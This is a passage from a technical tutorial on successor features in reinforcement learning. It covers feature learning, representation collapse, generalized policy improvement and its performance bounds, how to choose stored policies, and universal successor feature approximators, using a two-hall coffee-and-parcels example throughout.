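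The features were easy to learn, though, because the network's inputs included a record of which objects the agent had picked up before and after each step, and subtracting one from the other shows what it picked up in that step. The 20 training tasks also varied all three rewards independently. If every past task had given the same reward for coffee and parcels, a single feature, the total number of items, would have fitted all the data, and the agent could not have represented a task that rewarded the two differently.

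Hand-made features can also give an agent less obvious help by encoding the test tasks in advance. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four targets and then had to reach eight new ones. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test rewards into the features before training started. This is legitimate for a study of transfer, but most designers will not know this much about future tasks.

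Neither version needs a perfect list of features. Barreto and colleagues added 15 worthless objects of six new classes, so that six of the ten features were irrelevant to the reward, and in other runs they added random noise to every feature. Both changes lowered performance, but gradually, and their effects roughly added up. Revising the list later causes more trouble. A significant change to φ makes every stored ψ out of date, because each ψ is a sum of features the agent no longer uses.

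### Features learned by redrawing the screen

An agent that sees only raw pixels isn't given a list of objects to use as features, so it has to learn them. In *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) built an early system that learned φ, ψ and w from images. They wanted features that predict the immediate reward and also distinguish states. Reward alone can't distinguish most states in a maze, because they give the same reward.

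Their network maps the image to φ, which feeds three branches. The first predicts the reward as φ · w, and the second predicts ψ for each action. The third is a decoder trained to reconstruct the image from φ, so φ has to retain the image's content. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts φ, w and the decoder to reduce the reward and reconstruction errors. The second holds φ fixed and adjusts only the ψ branch, so that errors in ψ don't alter the features.

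Kulkarni and colleagues tested the system in a grid maze and in a four-room map built with the Doom video game engine. In the Doom map, the reward was -0.01 for each step and 1 for collecting an item in another room. In both environments, the system did about as well as a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural-network version of Q-learning. Separate storage therefore neither helped nor noticeably hurt performance on a single task.

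The advantage appeared when the researchers changed the reward. After training the agent in the maze, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3 and updated only w. The value of the best action at the far corner soon settled at its new level. This was a mild test because the goal stayed in the same place, so the agent could keep following the same path. It showed that the values adapted, but not whether the agent would have behaved well if the goal had moved.

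Learning features by reconstructing the image has a drawback, which the researchers partly recognised when they named the learning of discriminative features as a major open issue. Reconstruction error depends mostly on whatever fills the image, so the features may capture wallpaper that covers thousands of pixels but miss a key that covers a dozen, even if the key decides the reward. The features are also hard to interpret. A person can inspect the image decoded from the features of a single moment, but ψ sums features over many moments, and the decoder is never trained on such sums.

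### Disentangled features

Disentangled features are meant to describe a scene by the few things that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) examines how many goals such features would cover.

They divided the range of each factor into equal bins and made each bin a yes-or-no feature, for example "the square is in the leftmost ninth of the room". The agent learns one policy for each bin, without external reward. With k factors and m bins per factor, it learns k × m policies. A goal specifies a bin for some factors and leaves the rest unspecified, so there are (m + 1)ᵏ possible goals. Six factors with nine bins each require 54 policies and give a million possible goals.

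The theorem shows that the agent can achieve all of these goals with generalized policy improvement, which in each state takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. In the proof, the agent always works on the unmet part of the goal that is easiest to reach, and never undoes a part it has already met. The theorem requires that the agent can change each factor without disturbing the others, and that the order of the steps does not matter, so it covers tidying toys into a box but not cooking a meal. It guarantees only that the agent reaches the goal eventually, possibly by a slow route.

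Grimm and colleagues tried this in Spriteworld, a two-dimensional room with an agent, a circle and a square. The agent can drag an object only while standing on it. They drew three tasks from each of seven classes, ranging from "agent to the top" to "square to the top left and circle to the bottom right", and averaged the results over three random seeds. The agent with stored policies solved most tasks within about 50,000 steps, whereas DQN typically needed more than 400,000. DIAYN, which also trains without rewards, learned to move the agent but never learned to move the objects.

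The comparison with DQN leaves out the practice phase, during which the agent had unlimited access to the room. The features were the true coordinates of the agent and objects, so the experiment did not test whether a network can learn disentangled features. The room also doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition, because the agent has to walk to the square and travel with it, so moving the square also changes the agent's position. The good results therefore suggest that the method tolerates some dependence between factors, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

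For comparison, the researchers rotated the coordinates to make "entangled" features, and the benefit shrank considerably. The features were bins, and a bin of a rotated coordinate is a diagonal strip of the room. No weighted sum of a few diagonal strips gives exactly "the top third". If the features had been the raw coordinates, rotating them would have done no harm, just as an agent can store the sum and difference of coffees and parcels without losing anything. With yes-or-no features, choosing ones that people can easily interpret also affects which rewards the agent can express.

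### Representation collapse

When a network learns φ and ψ together, the obvious training signal is the error in the Bellman equation for ψ:

‖ φ + γ · ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ‖²

If the features are fixed, this works as it did in the two-hall world. But if the network is also allowed to change φ, it can bring the error to zero without learning anything about the environment. For example, it can set φ to 1 at every step, whatever the agent collects, so that the feature counts only time steps. In the two-hall world, ψ is then 1 in hall B and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 in hall A for both actions and every policy, and the error is zero everywhere.

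This failure is called representation collapse. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in tasks that never end, the error is zero whenever φ is a constant c₁, ψ is a constant c₂, and c₁ = (1 − γ) c₂. For example, with a discount of 0.99, setting φ to 1 and ψ to 100 gives zero error. The proof doesn't show that training will find such solutions, so the researchers also trained an agent with this loss on images of a two-room maze. The agent performed poorly, and its successor features for different situations became nearly parallel, with the average cosine similarity between pairs approaching 1. They also did not form distinct clusters.

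An engineer can detect the problem from features that barely differ between states and a return that stays low. The training loss doesn't help, because a collapsed network has a very low loss.

Learning features by predicting rewards can also make them collapse. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, nearly every reward is 0, so a network that adjusts both φ and w to predict rewards can be accurate most of the time by shrinking φ towards zero. Chua and colleagues cite earlier work where this happened.

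Several measures prevent collapse, each at a cost:

- Fixed features cannot collapse. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) reports no collapse for this reason, and warns that the danger would return if the agent had to learn its features. The fixed features may be hand-made or even random, but random ones can miss what matters.
- A decoder rules out constant features because nobody can redraw different images from the same numbers. Some of the network's capacity then goes into irrelevant detail.
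- An orthogonality penalty pushes the features of randomly chosen states apart, while a second term keeps the features of consecutive states similar. The extra calculation slows training.
- Pretraining settles the features before the task begins, but the agent may need another round when the environment changes.

### Letting the reward shape the features

Chua and colleagues avoid the problematic loss altogether. Their method, Simple SFs, uses two others. The first trains only the prices:

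( r − φ · w )², with φ held fixed

Holding φ fixed, an operation known as a stop-gradient, closes off the route through shrinking features. In the four-room test, agents without it learned worse. The second loss is the ordinary Q-learning error, with ψ · w written in place of Q:

( r + γ · max ψ(s′, a′) · w − ψ(s, a) · w )²

The maximum is over actions a′. This loss trains both ψ and the image-processing layers that produce φ. Constant features no longer give zero error because rewards differ between states.

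The researchers compared Simple SFs with a DQN variant and with agents that used a decoder, an orthogonality penalty, random features or pretraining. All agents saw only pixels, and each experiment used five random seeds. In the mazes, the agents faced two tasks in turn and then repeated both. Each task lasted one million steps in 10 × 10 grids and five million in a 3D four-room building. The tasks differed in where the reward was, in the layout, or in both. The researchers also tested the agents on simulated robots, with tasks such as running forwards and then backwards.

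Simple SFs matched or beat the alternatives in most of these tests, and its lead was clearest when the researchers deleted the agent's stored experience at each change of task. In one version of the four-room building, two rooms had slippery floors that replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. When the floors replaced at least 30% of moves, every other successor-feature method failed to learn the second task. On a single task, though, Simple SFs did about as well as DQN, and in one fully visible maze with stored experience intact, the agent with the orthogonality penalty did slightly better.

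That agent also produced well-separated clusters of features in mazes where it learned poor policies. Avoiding collapse is necessary, but it does not guarantee that the agent can use the features to choose good actions.

It is less clear that Simple SFs learns true successor features. Chua and colleagues argue that minimising their losses also minimises the standard one, but their proof shows only that the correction to ψ equals the standard correction projected onto w. Training therefore doesn't correct errors in ψ that cancel out at the current prices. In the two-hall world at prices of (1, 1), the best plan is left and then right, with ψ = (2, 1.5) and a value of 3.5. A network that stored (0, 3.5) would give the same value, so its training error would be zero. If coffee then became worthless, the correct value would be 1.5, but the network would still return 3.5. Training at many different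 prices doesn't fully solve this, because the network receives w as an input and could store a different wrong answer for each set of prices.

The evidence that this doesn't happen is indirect. The researchers trained a separate network to compute the true successor representation from the learned ψ. Its error was low whether the agent saw the whole maze or only its surroundings, while features trained with a decoder did badly when the agent saw the whole maze. So ψ contains information about where the agent will go, but this doesn't show that ψ gives correct values when the rewards change. The task-switching experiments don't show it either, because ψ kept learning after each change. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a more direct, though easy, test in which they updated only w.

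### Training features separately or together

Research since 2025 has repeatedly returned to the question of whether to learn φ before ψ or both at once. Learning φ first does not ensure that the features suit the predictions built on them, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that the errors of the two stages can compound. Learning both at once risks collapse. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a related problem, that training features together with the targets they predict can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. Its own method feeds the learned features into a further non-linear network to obtain Q. This tolerates features that are only roughly right, but the value is then no longer a weighted sum that a person could break down into the contribution of each feature.

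*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that joint training works in one case. The network predicts the features of a state the agent will reach a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. In a finite world and under restrictive assumptions, minimising the prediction error produces both φ and ψ, as two parts of an approximate successor representation. The result does not extend to large image-based tasks, where collapse is a bigger concern.

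*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) builds on Simple SFs and addresses environments whose dynamics change. In these environments, both φ and ψ must keep adapting, which can make learning unstable and cause new knowledge to overwrite old.

A different approach picks features for which ψ needs no learning at all. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under a policy. An eigenvector is a feature whose expected value at the next step is a fixed multiple λ of its present value. Its expected discounted sum is therefore

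φ + γλφ + γ²λ²φ + … = φ / (1 − γλ)

If a feature keeps 90% of its value from step to step on average and the discount is 0.5, its expected discounted sum is 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, times its present value. The agent then only has to learn the reward weights, which it does by ordinary regression on the immediate reward. This involves no prediction error that could be reduced by making the features constant.

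The convenience depends on knowing the transition matrix, or at least its eigenvectors, which are specific to one policy and change when the dynamics do. A complete set of eigenvectors can express every reward, but it needs as many features as there are state-action pairs, and a smaller set can express only some rewards. The features are also hard to interpret. An eigenvector is usually nonzero in every part of the environment, and an owner cannot tell from a prediction that "feature 7 will total 1.8" whether any coffee is coming. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) addresses the choice of features directly, but the best choice depends on whether the features are for the agent alone or also for people who have to read its predictions.

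## Reusing stored policies when the reward changes

When the reward changes, an agent with successor features can find a new policy with very little new experience. It works out the new reward weights, recalculates the value of each stored policy, and uses generalized policy improvement (GPI), taking the action with the highest value under any of those policies. If its predictions are accurate, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the best stored one, and often better. How close it comes to the best possible policy depends mainly on which policies the agent has stored.

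### From new rewards to new actions

The procedure is short:

```
collect some steps under the new reward, each with features φ and reward r
w ← the weights that minimise the sum of ( r − φ · w )² over those steps
in each state s:
    for each stored policy i and each action a:
        value(i, a) ← ψᵢ(s, a) · w
    take the action with the highest value(i, a) under any policy i
```

Suppose the agent in the two-hall world has stored ψ for "always left" and "always right" but does not know the current reward weights. It goes left in hall A and receives a reward of 2 for two coffees, then goes right in hall B and receives 3 for three parcels. Only a weight of 1 for each item fits both rewards. If the rewards are noisy, the agent can average out the noise over more steps. For example, two trips that bring two coffees each and give rewards of 2.2 and 1.8 again yield a coffee weight of 1. Estimating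 the weights by regression is much easier than learning a value function, because the regression only has to fit the reward at each step, not predict future rewards.

The steps have to be varied, though. An agent that only goes left never sees a parcel, so any parcel price fits its data. If coffees and parcels always came in equal numbers, the data would determine only the sum of the two prices. Regression on the learned features of a large pretrained model can fail in further ways. Sometimes the agent can skip the regression because someone states the weights. Barreto and colleagues point out that the weights could also depend directly on what the agent observes, such as a price list on the wall, so that it would know them before receiving any reward.

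Multiplying each stored ψ by the new weights is called generalized policy evaluation. At prices of (1, 1) it gives these values:

| Hall | Action now | Value if "always left" follows | Value if "always right" follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A | right | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | left | 1 | 1 |
| B | right | 3 | 3 |

Left has the highest value in hall A, 3.5, and right has the highest value in hall B, 3. The GPI agent therefore goes left and then right, earning 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. This is the best possible return, although each stored policy is worth only 2.5 from hall A.

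The two-hall world doesn't show why an agent would need several policies, because the "always right" column contains the highest value in both halls, and ordinary policy improvement on "always right" alone would find the same plan. GPI has an advantage when different policies are best in different places. In a building with two wings, for example, one stored policy might fetch coffee in the east wing but stand still in the west wing, while another does the reverse. Ordinary improvement on the first policy doesn't help in the west wing if the coffee there is several steps away, because taking one step towards it and then standing still earns nothing. A GPI agent can draw on both policies, so it fetches coffee in both wings.

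### Why GPI never does worse than the stored policies

In their original paper on successor features, Barreto and colleagues proved two theorems about this procedure. The first compares the GPI policy with the stored ones. If every estimated value is within ε of the true value, then for every state and action

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here Q is the value of the GPI policy and Qᵢ is the value of stored policy i, both under the new reward.

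The case of exact values, where ε is 0, shows why this holds. An agent that uses GPI for one step and then commits to whichever stored policy looked best does at least as well as any single stored policy, because it could have followed that policy from the start. If it uses GPI for two steps before committing, it does no worse, because at the second step it can still choose the policy it would have committed to. The same is true of each further step, and an agent that never commits is the GPI agent.

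If its value estimates are off by up to ε, the agent may overrate one action and underrate another, and so choose an action worth up to 2ε less than the best. If it does this at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. This bound is 4ε for a discount of 0.5 and 40ε for a discount of 0.95.

GPI is of little use while the reward stays the same, because each newly improved policy is at least as good in every state as the ones before it, so the agent can discard the old ones. After the reward changes, an old policy may be useful again, but only if the agent can evaluate it with little effort. If the agent had to relearn the value of every old policy from experience, it could spend the same effort on learning the new task. Successor features let it evaluate the old policies under the new reward without this relearning.

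### How much the distance between tasks matters

The second theorem compares the GPI policy with the best possible one. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own reward weights wⱼ, and it limits the loss on a new task with weights w:

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φₘₐₓ · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Q* is the best achievable value on the new task, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The minimum selects the most similar task for which the agent has a policy. φₘₐₓ is the length of the largest feature vector that one step can produce, and multiplying it by the distance between weights gives the largest possible change in the reward for one step. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up that change over all future steps. The factor of 2 appears because changing the reward can both raise what the best policy earns and lower what the old policy earns.

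In the two-hall world, "always left" is optimal for prices of (1, 0) and "always right" for prices of (0, 1). Both tasks are a distance of 1 from (1, 1). The largest feature vector is the three parcels in hall B, so φₘₐₓ is 3. Since the values are exact, the theorem bounds the loss at 2 / 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 12. The best possible value is only 3.5 and no reward is negative, so no policy could lose more than 3.5, and the GPI agent loses nothing.

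The bound is so loose partly because it assumes that the reward changes by the largest possible amount at every step, forever. It also ignores the benefit of combining policies. The proof uses only the nearest stored policy, so the same limit of 12 applies to an agent that follows "always left" throughout, even though that agent loses only 1. The bound also depends on distances between weights, which can be large even when the best policy is the same, as when every price doubles.

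Barreto and colleagues suggest using these distances to manage memory. The agent could store a new policy only when its weights are far enough from all the stored ones, or replace the nearest policy once memory is full. They also note that storing enough tasks, spread evenly over the space of weights, would guarantee good performance on every task. Taken literally, this is very wasteful. The two-hall world has only four policies, but guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.4 there would require a stored task within 1/30 of any new one. For prices between 0 and 1, a square grid of such tasks has 484 points.

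### Objects in four rooms and targets for a robot arm

The theorems guarantee little in practice, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. The largest one in the original paper used the sequence of 250 object-collecting tasks in four rooms. The successor-feature agent stored a new ψ for each task and chose its actions by GPI over all the stored ψ. The paper compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which started afresh on each task, and with probabilistic policy reuse, which also keeps its old policies. In each run, probabilistic policy reuse picks one old policy, favouring those that have scored well, and uses it to choose some of the actions.

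Policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and the successor-feature agent earned more than twice as much as policy reuse. Policy reuse has to try an old policy on the new task to evaluate it, and it follows only one old policy per run. The successor-feature agent can calculate the value of every stored policy as soon as it has estimated the weights, and it can switch between policies at each step. All the agents kept learning during each task, so the averages reflect both a good start and faster learning afterwards. The agents also received a signal whenever the task changed.

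In the robot-arm experiment, the researchers gave the agent the weights for each target, so it did not have to estimate them by regression. While the agent trained on one of its four targets, its return also rose on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. The second theorem does not explain this. Each target's weights were 1 for the distance to that target and 0 for the distances to the other 11, so any two targets were √2 apart in weight space, even if they were next to each other on the table. The arm presumably did well because a movement towards one target often helps with a neighbouring one.

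The follow-up paper *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) moved the object-collecting task to a 3D room that the agent saw only through first-person images. The room contained five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and a new object appeared whenever the agent picked one up. After training on a few base tasks, the agent faced new combinations of rewards for the four types. The version that only estimated the weights and applied GPI performed well almost immediately, but agents that learned in the ordinary way eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks. Another version, which started with GPI and then learned a specialised policy for each new task, did best on almost all of them.

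This agent also coped with tasks that penalised some types of object, although its base tasks had contained only positive rewards. In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in a simpler setting, a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects of two types, which they call coffee and food in their article for general readers. The agent first learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. Its new task was then to collect coffee and avoid food. The agent did reasonably well immediately, while Q-learning started very badly and overtook it only after long training.

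The agent can avoid food without having practised it because ψ includes the food that each stored policy will pick up by accident. If the coffee-seeking policy would pick up two plates of food after one step and none after another, a negative reward for food raises the second step's value relative to the first. But the stored policy does not avoid food later on, so the agent's predictions are too pessimistic about routes where it could easily do so.

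### Rewards the features cannot express

The first theorem holds for any reward, provided the agent can evaluate its stored policies, but the second assumes that the new reward is a weighted sum of the features. The 2018 paper removes this assumption. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the closest reward that the features can express, and rⱼ the reward for which stored policy j is optimal. The largest loss is then at most

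2 / (1 − γ) · ( ‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε )

where ‖ ‖ now stands for the largest difference on any single step. The first term in the brackets is the cost of the missing features, and it is zero when the features can express the reward exactly.

When the agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing in at least two parcels at once, the best fit was a reward of 0.3 per parcel. This fitted reward is off by 0.1 in hall B and by 0.3 in hall A, so the first term of the bound is 0.3. The second term is zero because "always right" is optimal for any positive reward per parcel when coffee is worth nothing. With exact values, the bound is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Using the fitted reward, the agent overestimates how much it will earn, but it still goes right twice, which is optimal for the true reward.

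Barreto and colleagues also found that the rewards of the base tasks can serve as features. If the base tasks vary enough, any reward that is a weighted sum of the original features is also a weighted sum of the base rewards. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary value, the expected discounted reward that one policy would earn on one base task. The agent can learn these entries from the rewards it receives, so errors in its learned features don't spread into ψ. Learning φ and ψ together had been unstable in the researchers' trials.

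Another version of the 3D experiment tested the method with inadequate features, using base tasks that could only express rewards in which two of the object types were worth the same. Performance sometimes dropped on new tasks that rewarded these two types differently, but generally not by much.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more flexible form of reward. Its agent has a separate entry for each possible feature vector, instead of one sum per feature, and a new reward function can assign any reward to each vector. In the two-hall world, "three parcels at once" would have its own entry and reward, so the agent could exactly represent a reward for bringing in at least two parcels. However, the number of entries grows quickly with the number of features, and the agent has to learn the reward for each vector separately.

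### Which policies to store

Even if its features can express every reward, an agent may lack the stored policies it needs for a new task. Barreto and colleagues show this with hypothetical base tasks in which every object has a negative reward. Because the weights can be negative, these tasks can express exactly the same set of new rewards as tasks with positive ones. But the best policy on every base task is to stand still, and an agent that has stored only such policies will do badly when objects become valuable.

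Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, propose storing one policy per feature, which collects that feature and avoids all the others. They train each policy by giving its own feature a positive weight and every other feature a negative one. A coffee-collecting policy trained this way walks around the food, whereas the usual one, trained with a weight of zero on food, walks straight through it. They prove that, for n features, these n policies and GPI are enough to earn the highest possible total reward for every choice of weights.

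The proof requires deterministic dynamics, because when transitions are random a policy may pick up the wrong item by accident. It also requires that the agent can reach each feature without triggering the others. The proof considers only undiscounted total reward, so it does not distinguish a policy that collects everything quickly from one that takes much longer.

Alver and Precup tested the idea in the same kind of grid, with two types of item and 17 combinations of reward weights in which at least one type was not harmful. Their two policies did well on all 17, and adding up to three more policies made no difference. The usual pair, trained with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), did poorly when one type was harmful. The 2020 study got a better result with a similar pair when the task was to seek coffee and avoid food. The findings are compatible because the 2020 study compared its agent with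 a beginner on one such task, while Alver and Precup compared the usual pair with a better-chosen one.

Other tasks had no fixed reward weights for the item types, such as collecting whichever type was more plentiful. For these, a second learner chose new weights in each state and GPI turned them into actions, a method called the Option Keyboard. With the independent policies, the agent learned faster than with the usual pair and eventually performed about as well as a DQN trained directly on the task. In another test, the weights changed every 500,000 steps and the agent had to infer them by regression. The independent policies again adapted better than the usual pair, and DQN sometimes failed badly on tasks it had already encountered.

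Alver and Precup considered it impractical to guarantee the best discounted return, since there are infinitely many possible weights and each might need its own policy. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show that a finite set can be enough, because many weights share the same best policy. They borrow the idea of a convex coverage set from research on agents with several objectives. Such a set contains a best policy for every choice of weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect which policy is best, so they only consider weights that add up to 1. For the two-hall world, the set has three members:

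| Price of coffee (parcels cost the rest) | Best policy | ψ from hall A |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | right, then right | (0, 2.5) |
| between 1/3 and 3/4 | left, then right | (2, 1.5) |
| above 3/4 | left, then left | (2.5, 0) |

The fourth policy, right and then left, is never the best at these prices.

Their algorithm, SFOLS, finds the set without trying every price. It starts at the extremes, learning "always left" at (1, 0) and "always right" at (0, 1). It then finds the corner, the prices at which the best stored policy changes from one to the other. This corner is at (0.5, 0.5), where both policies are worth 1.25. SFOLS trains there and finds the policy of going left and then right, worth 1.75, which creates new corners at coffee prices of 1/3 and 3/4. Training at those corners finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

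Checking only the corners is safe. Between two neighbouring corners, the value of the best stored policy is a straight line in the price, while the best possible value is a line or curve that bends upwards, so the gap between them is largest at one of the ends. If there are several corners, SFOLS first trains at the one with the largest possible gain, calculated from the highest value consistent with the results so far. Here it starts at 1/3, where the possible gain is 0.33, because the possible gain at 3/4 is only 0.25.

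GPI can outperform following the single best stored policy only while the set is incomplete, because once the set is complete, both are optimal for every choice of weights. In the two-hall world, GPI with only "always left" and "always right" is already optimal at every price, so the agent never needs to store the third policy. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine must trade off the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, GPI recovered the whole coverage set from three policies stored by Alegre and colleagues. On a simulated robot arm, SFOLS solved the problem after learning five policies, while the competing methods still had not solved it after 15.

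Alegre and colleagues also tested the independent policies in a version of the four rooms, where the policies did poorly. They attribute this to discounting, which the theory behind independent policies ignores. But the test weights were all zero or positive, so the comparison did not test the main strength of those policies, which is handling tasks where the agent must avoid something. The paper calls this restriction harmless because scaling the weights does not change the best policy, but multiplying by a positive number cannot make a negative weight positive. To make SFOLS cover avoidance, a designer has to add features for it, such as a count that goes down by 1 with each plate of food.

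A coverage set can also become very large, and one response is to make better use of fewer policies. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) chooses base policies for a learner that can change the weights it gives to GPI from state to state. This method needs fewer base policies than GPI-based methods to reach the optimal policy on new tasks, and its advantage grows with the number of features. It can also solve certain tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features.

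*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) represents the outcomes of all policies at once. For each state, the method calculates the full set of discounted feature totals that policies could achieve. An agent can then read off the best policy for a new reward, or a policy that imitates a demonstration, without choosing in advance which behaviours to store. The calculation requires an accurate model of the environment, and Brantley and colleagues say their implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

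### When GPI fails

GPI values an action by assuming that the agent will follow one of the stored policies afterwards, so it misses any plan whose benefit appears only after several steps that no stored policy would take. Suppose a parcel lies two steps to the right and every stored policy stands still. One step to the right followed by standing still earns nothing, so GPI values that step no higher than standing still. If the parcel were only one step away, the agent would step right and pick it up.

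Barreto and colleagues give a similar example with their commuter. On a day when both coffee and food matter, the best route goes to one café, then the other, then the office. The agent finds this route if it has stored a roundabout one through the park that connects the two cafés in that order. Otherwise, an agent using GPI never visits both cafés, however accurately it has valued each. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of successor features, which make it quick to evaluate a known policy on a new reward but don't directly provide the best policy for it.

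Inaccurate predictions also cause problems because GPI takes the highest value under any policy, so a single overestimate can override many correct entries. Suppose the agent's "always left" entry for going right in hall A is (0.5, 3.5) instead of (0.5, 1). At prices of (1, 1), going right then appears to be worth 4, more than the correct 3.5 for going left. The agent goes right twice and earns 2.5. Each additional stored policy adds entries that might be too high, so a larger library is not always better in practice.

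Barreto and colleagues handled this by continuing to update the stored policy whose value had determined the action. In the example, one trip to the right would correct the entry if η is 1. Overestimates are easier to fix this way than underestimates, because the agent acts on them and sees the result. If an entry is too low, the agent may avoid that action permanently. To keep updating a stored ψ, the agent needs to know which policy it describes, so the researchers also stored the reward weights of each old task.

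Better state features can also improve transfer. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) found that its hierarchical state features, used without GPI, transferred about as well as GPI with one input per state. Combining GPI with the hierarchical features worked better, which suggests that good state features and a good library of policies solve partly different problems.

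The guarantees also depend on fixed dynamics and a single decision maker. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies both conditions and examines what happens when several agents cooperate. Each agent's predictions depend on how its partners behave. For example, two robots may each have learned to fetch coffee while the other fetches parcels. If parcels become valuable and both robots switch policies, both may end up looking for parcels that the other has already taken. Neither robot could predict this from its stored values, which are accurate only if the other robot's behavior has not changed. For changed dynamics, *Robust Successor Features* adds to the bound a term that grows with the mismatch in dynamics. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends GPI and a similar bound on the loss to one setting with more than one decision maker, games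 in which two players take turns.

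## Training one model for rewards not yet known

A library of stored policies covers only the behaviours that someone chose to train, and generalized policy improvement (GPI) can't find a plan that needs several steps no stored policy would take. Researchers can instead train one neural network that takes a description of the task and returns the successor features of a policy suited to it. They first did this with hand-chosen features. Later they had the model learn its own features, so that training needs no rewards.

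### From a list of policies to one network

In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) replaced the separate ψ of each stored policy with a single network, ψ(s, a, z). The extra input z, often called the task vector, is a set of reward weights, and it specifies the policy that is best under those weights. As before, multiplying ψ by any other weights w gives that policy's value under w.

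In the two-hall world, the best plan changes when coffee's share of the price passes 1/3 and 3/4, so the correct totals jump there. Neural networks tend to change their output smoothly, so mistakes are most likely near such jumps.

To train the network, the agent takes a recorded step with features φ and next state s′, picks any z, and nudges ψ(s, a, z) towards

φ + γ · ψ(s′, a′, z)

where a′ is the action that maximises ψ(s′, a′, z) · z. The prices w don't appear, so one step of experience can train policies for tasks the agent has never tried.

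When a new task w′ arrives, the agent can set z to w′ and follow the resulting policy, or apply GPI to several values of z. Setting z to w′ removes the part of the GPI bound that depends on the distance between tasks, but the network may be inaccurate at w′ if it was never trained on nearby values of z.

Borsa and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a traveller in a new city. One place has excellent coffee, with features (1, 0), and another has excellent food, with features (0, 1). The traveller can go straight to either, or look around first and then choose among these and five places that offer some of both. Suppose looking around subtracts 0.05 from each feature and both weights are 0.71. Either specialist place is worth 0.71. The best mixed place, with features (0.71, 0.71), is worth about 1, or 0.93 after looking around. Under GPI with one coffee policy and one food policy, the traveller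 never looks around, because GPI values looking around as if the traveller will go to a specialist place afterwards. The network trained on the same two tasks soon came close to the best return, because its training also covered values of z between them.

The larger test used a 3D room with the same four types of object as the earlier GPI experiment. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and then faced new combinations of these rewards without further learning. It clearly outperformed networks that predicted values directly from the task description. GPI over the four training vectors did better than setting z to the new weights. Adding the new weights as a fifth vector sometimes made GPI perform worse, especially on tasks with negative rewards, probably because of errors in the predictions for that vector. When the researchers drew z from a wider range during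 training, setting z to the new weights worked almost as well as GPI.

### Finding features before the reward is known

The features in these experiments still had names, but an agent that must prepare for any reward needs features that nobody has matched to particular tasks. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defines the goal of zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent first observes steps without rewards and builds a compact representation of the environment. Someone then specifies a reward, and the agent must produce a good policy using only elementary calculations, without planning or further learning.

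*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* points out that there is no agreed limit on what counts as "elementary". It proposes a strict standard, instant extraction, under which the computation needed to find the policy must not grow with the number of behaviours in the model. Putting one task vector into a network meets this standard, but searching a library with GPI does not.

A few good features can cover many tasks. Suppose twelve rooms form a ring and the agent should be able to go to any of them. Giving each room its own feature would take twelve features, but two are enough if they are the cosine and sine of the room's angle. If φ is the current room's feature pair and z is the goal room's, the reward φ · z is 1 at the goal and falls steadily to −1 on the opposite side of the ring, so the agent takes the shorter way round and stays at the goal.

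Familiar, readable features can fail to represent some goals. In a square maze, the horizontal and vertical coordinates x and y fully describe the agent's position, but a reward of the form ax + by always peaks at the edge, so no choice of a and b sends the agent to a spot in the middle. The ring works because every room is the farthest one in some direction.

### The forward-backward factorization

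*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removed the separate step of choosing features. Its method starts from the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous states. Given a policy and a starting state and action, this measure gives the expected discounted number of future visits to any region.

A table of visits from every state to every other is impossible in a continuous world, so the forward-backward (FB) method approximates it as a product of two shorter lists of numbers:

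M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) · ρ(s⁺)

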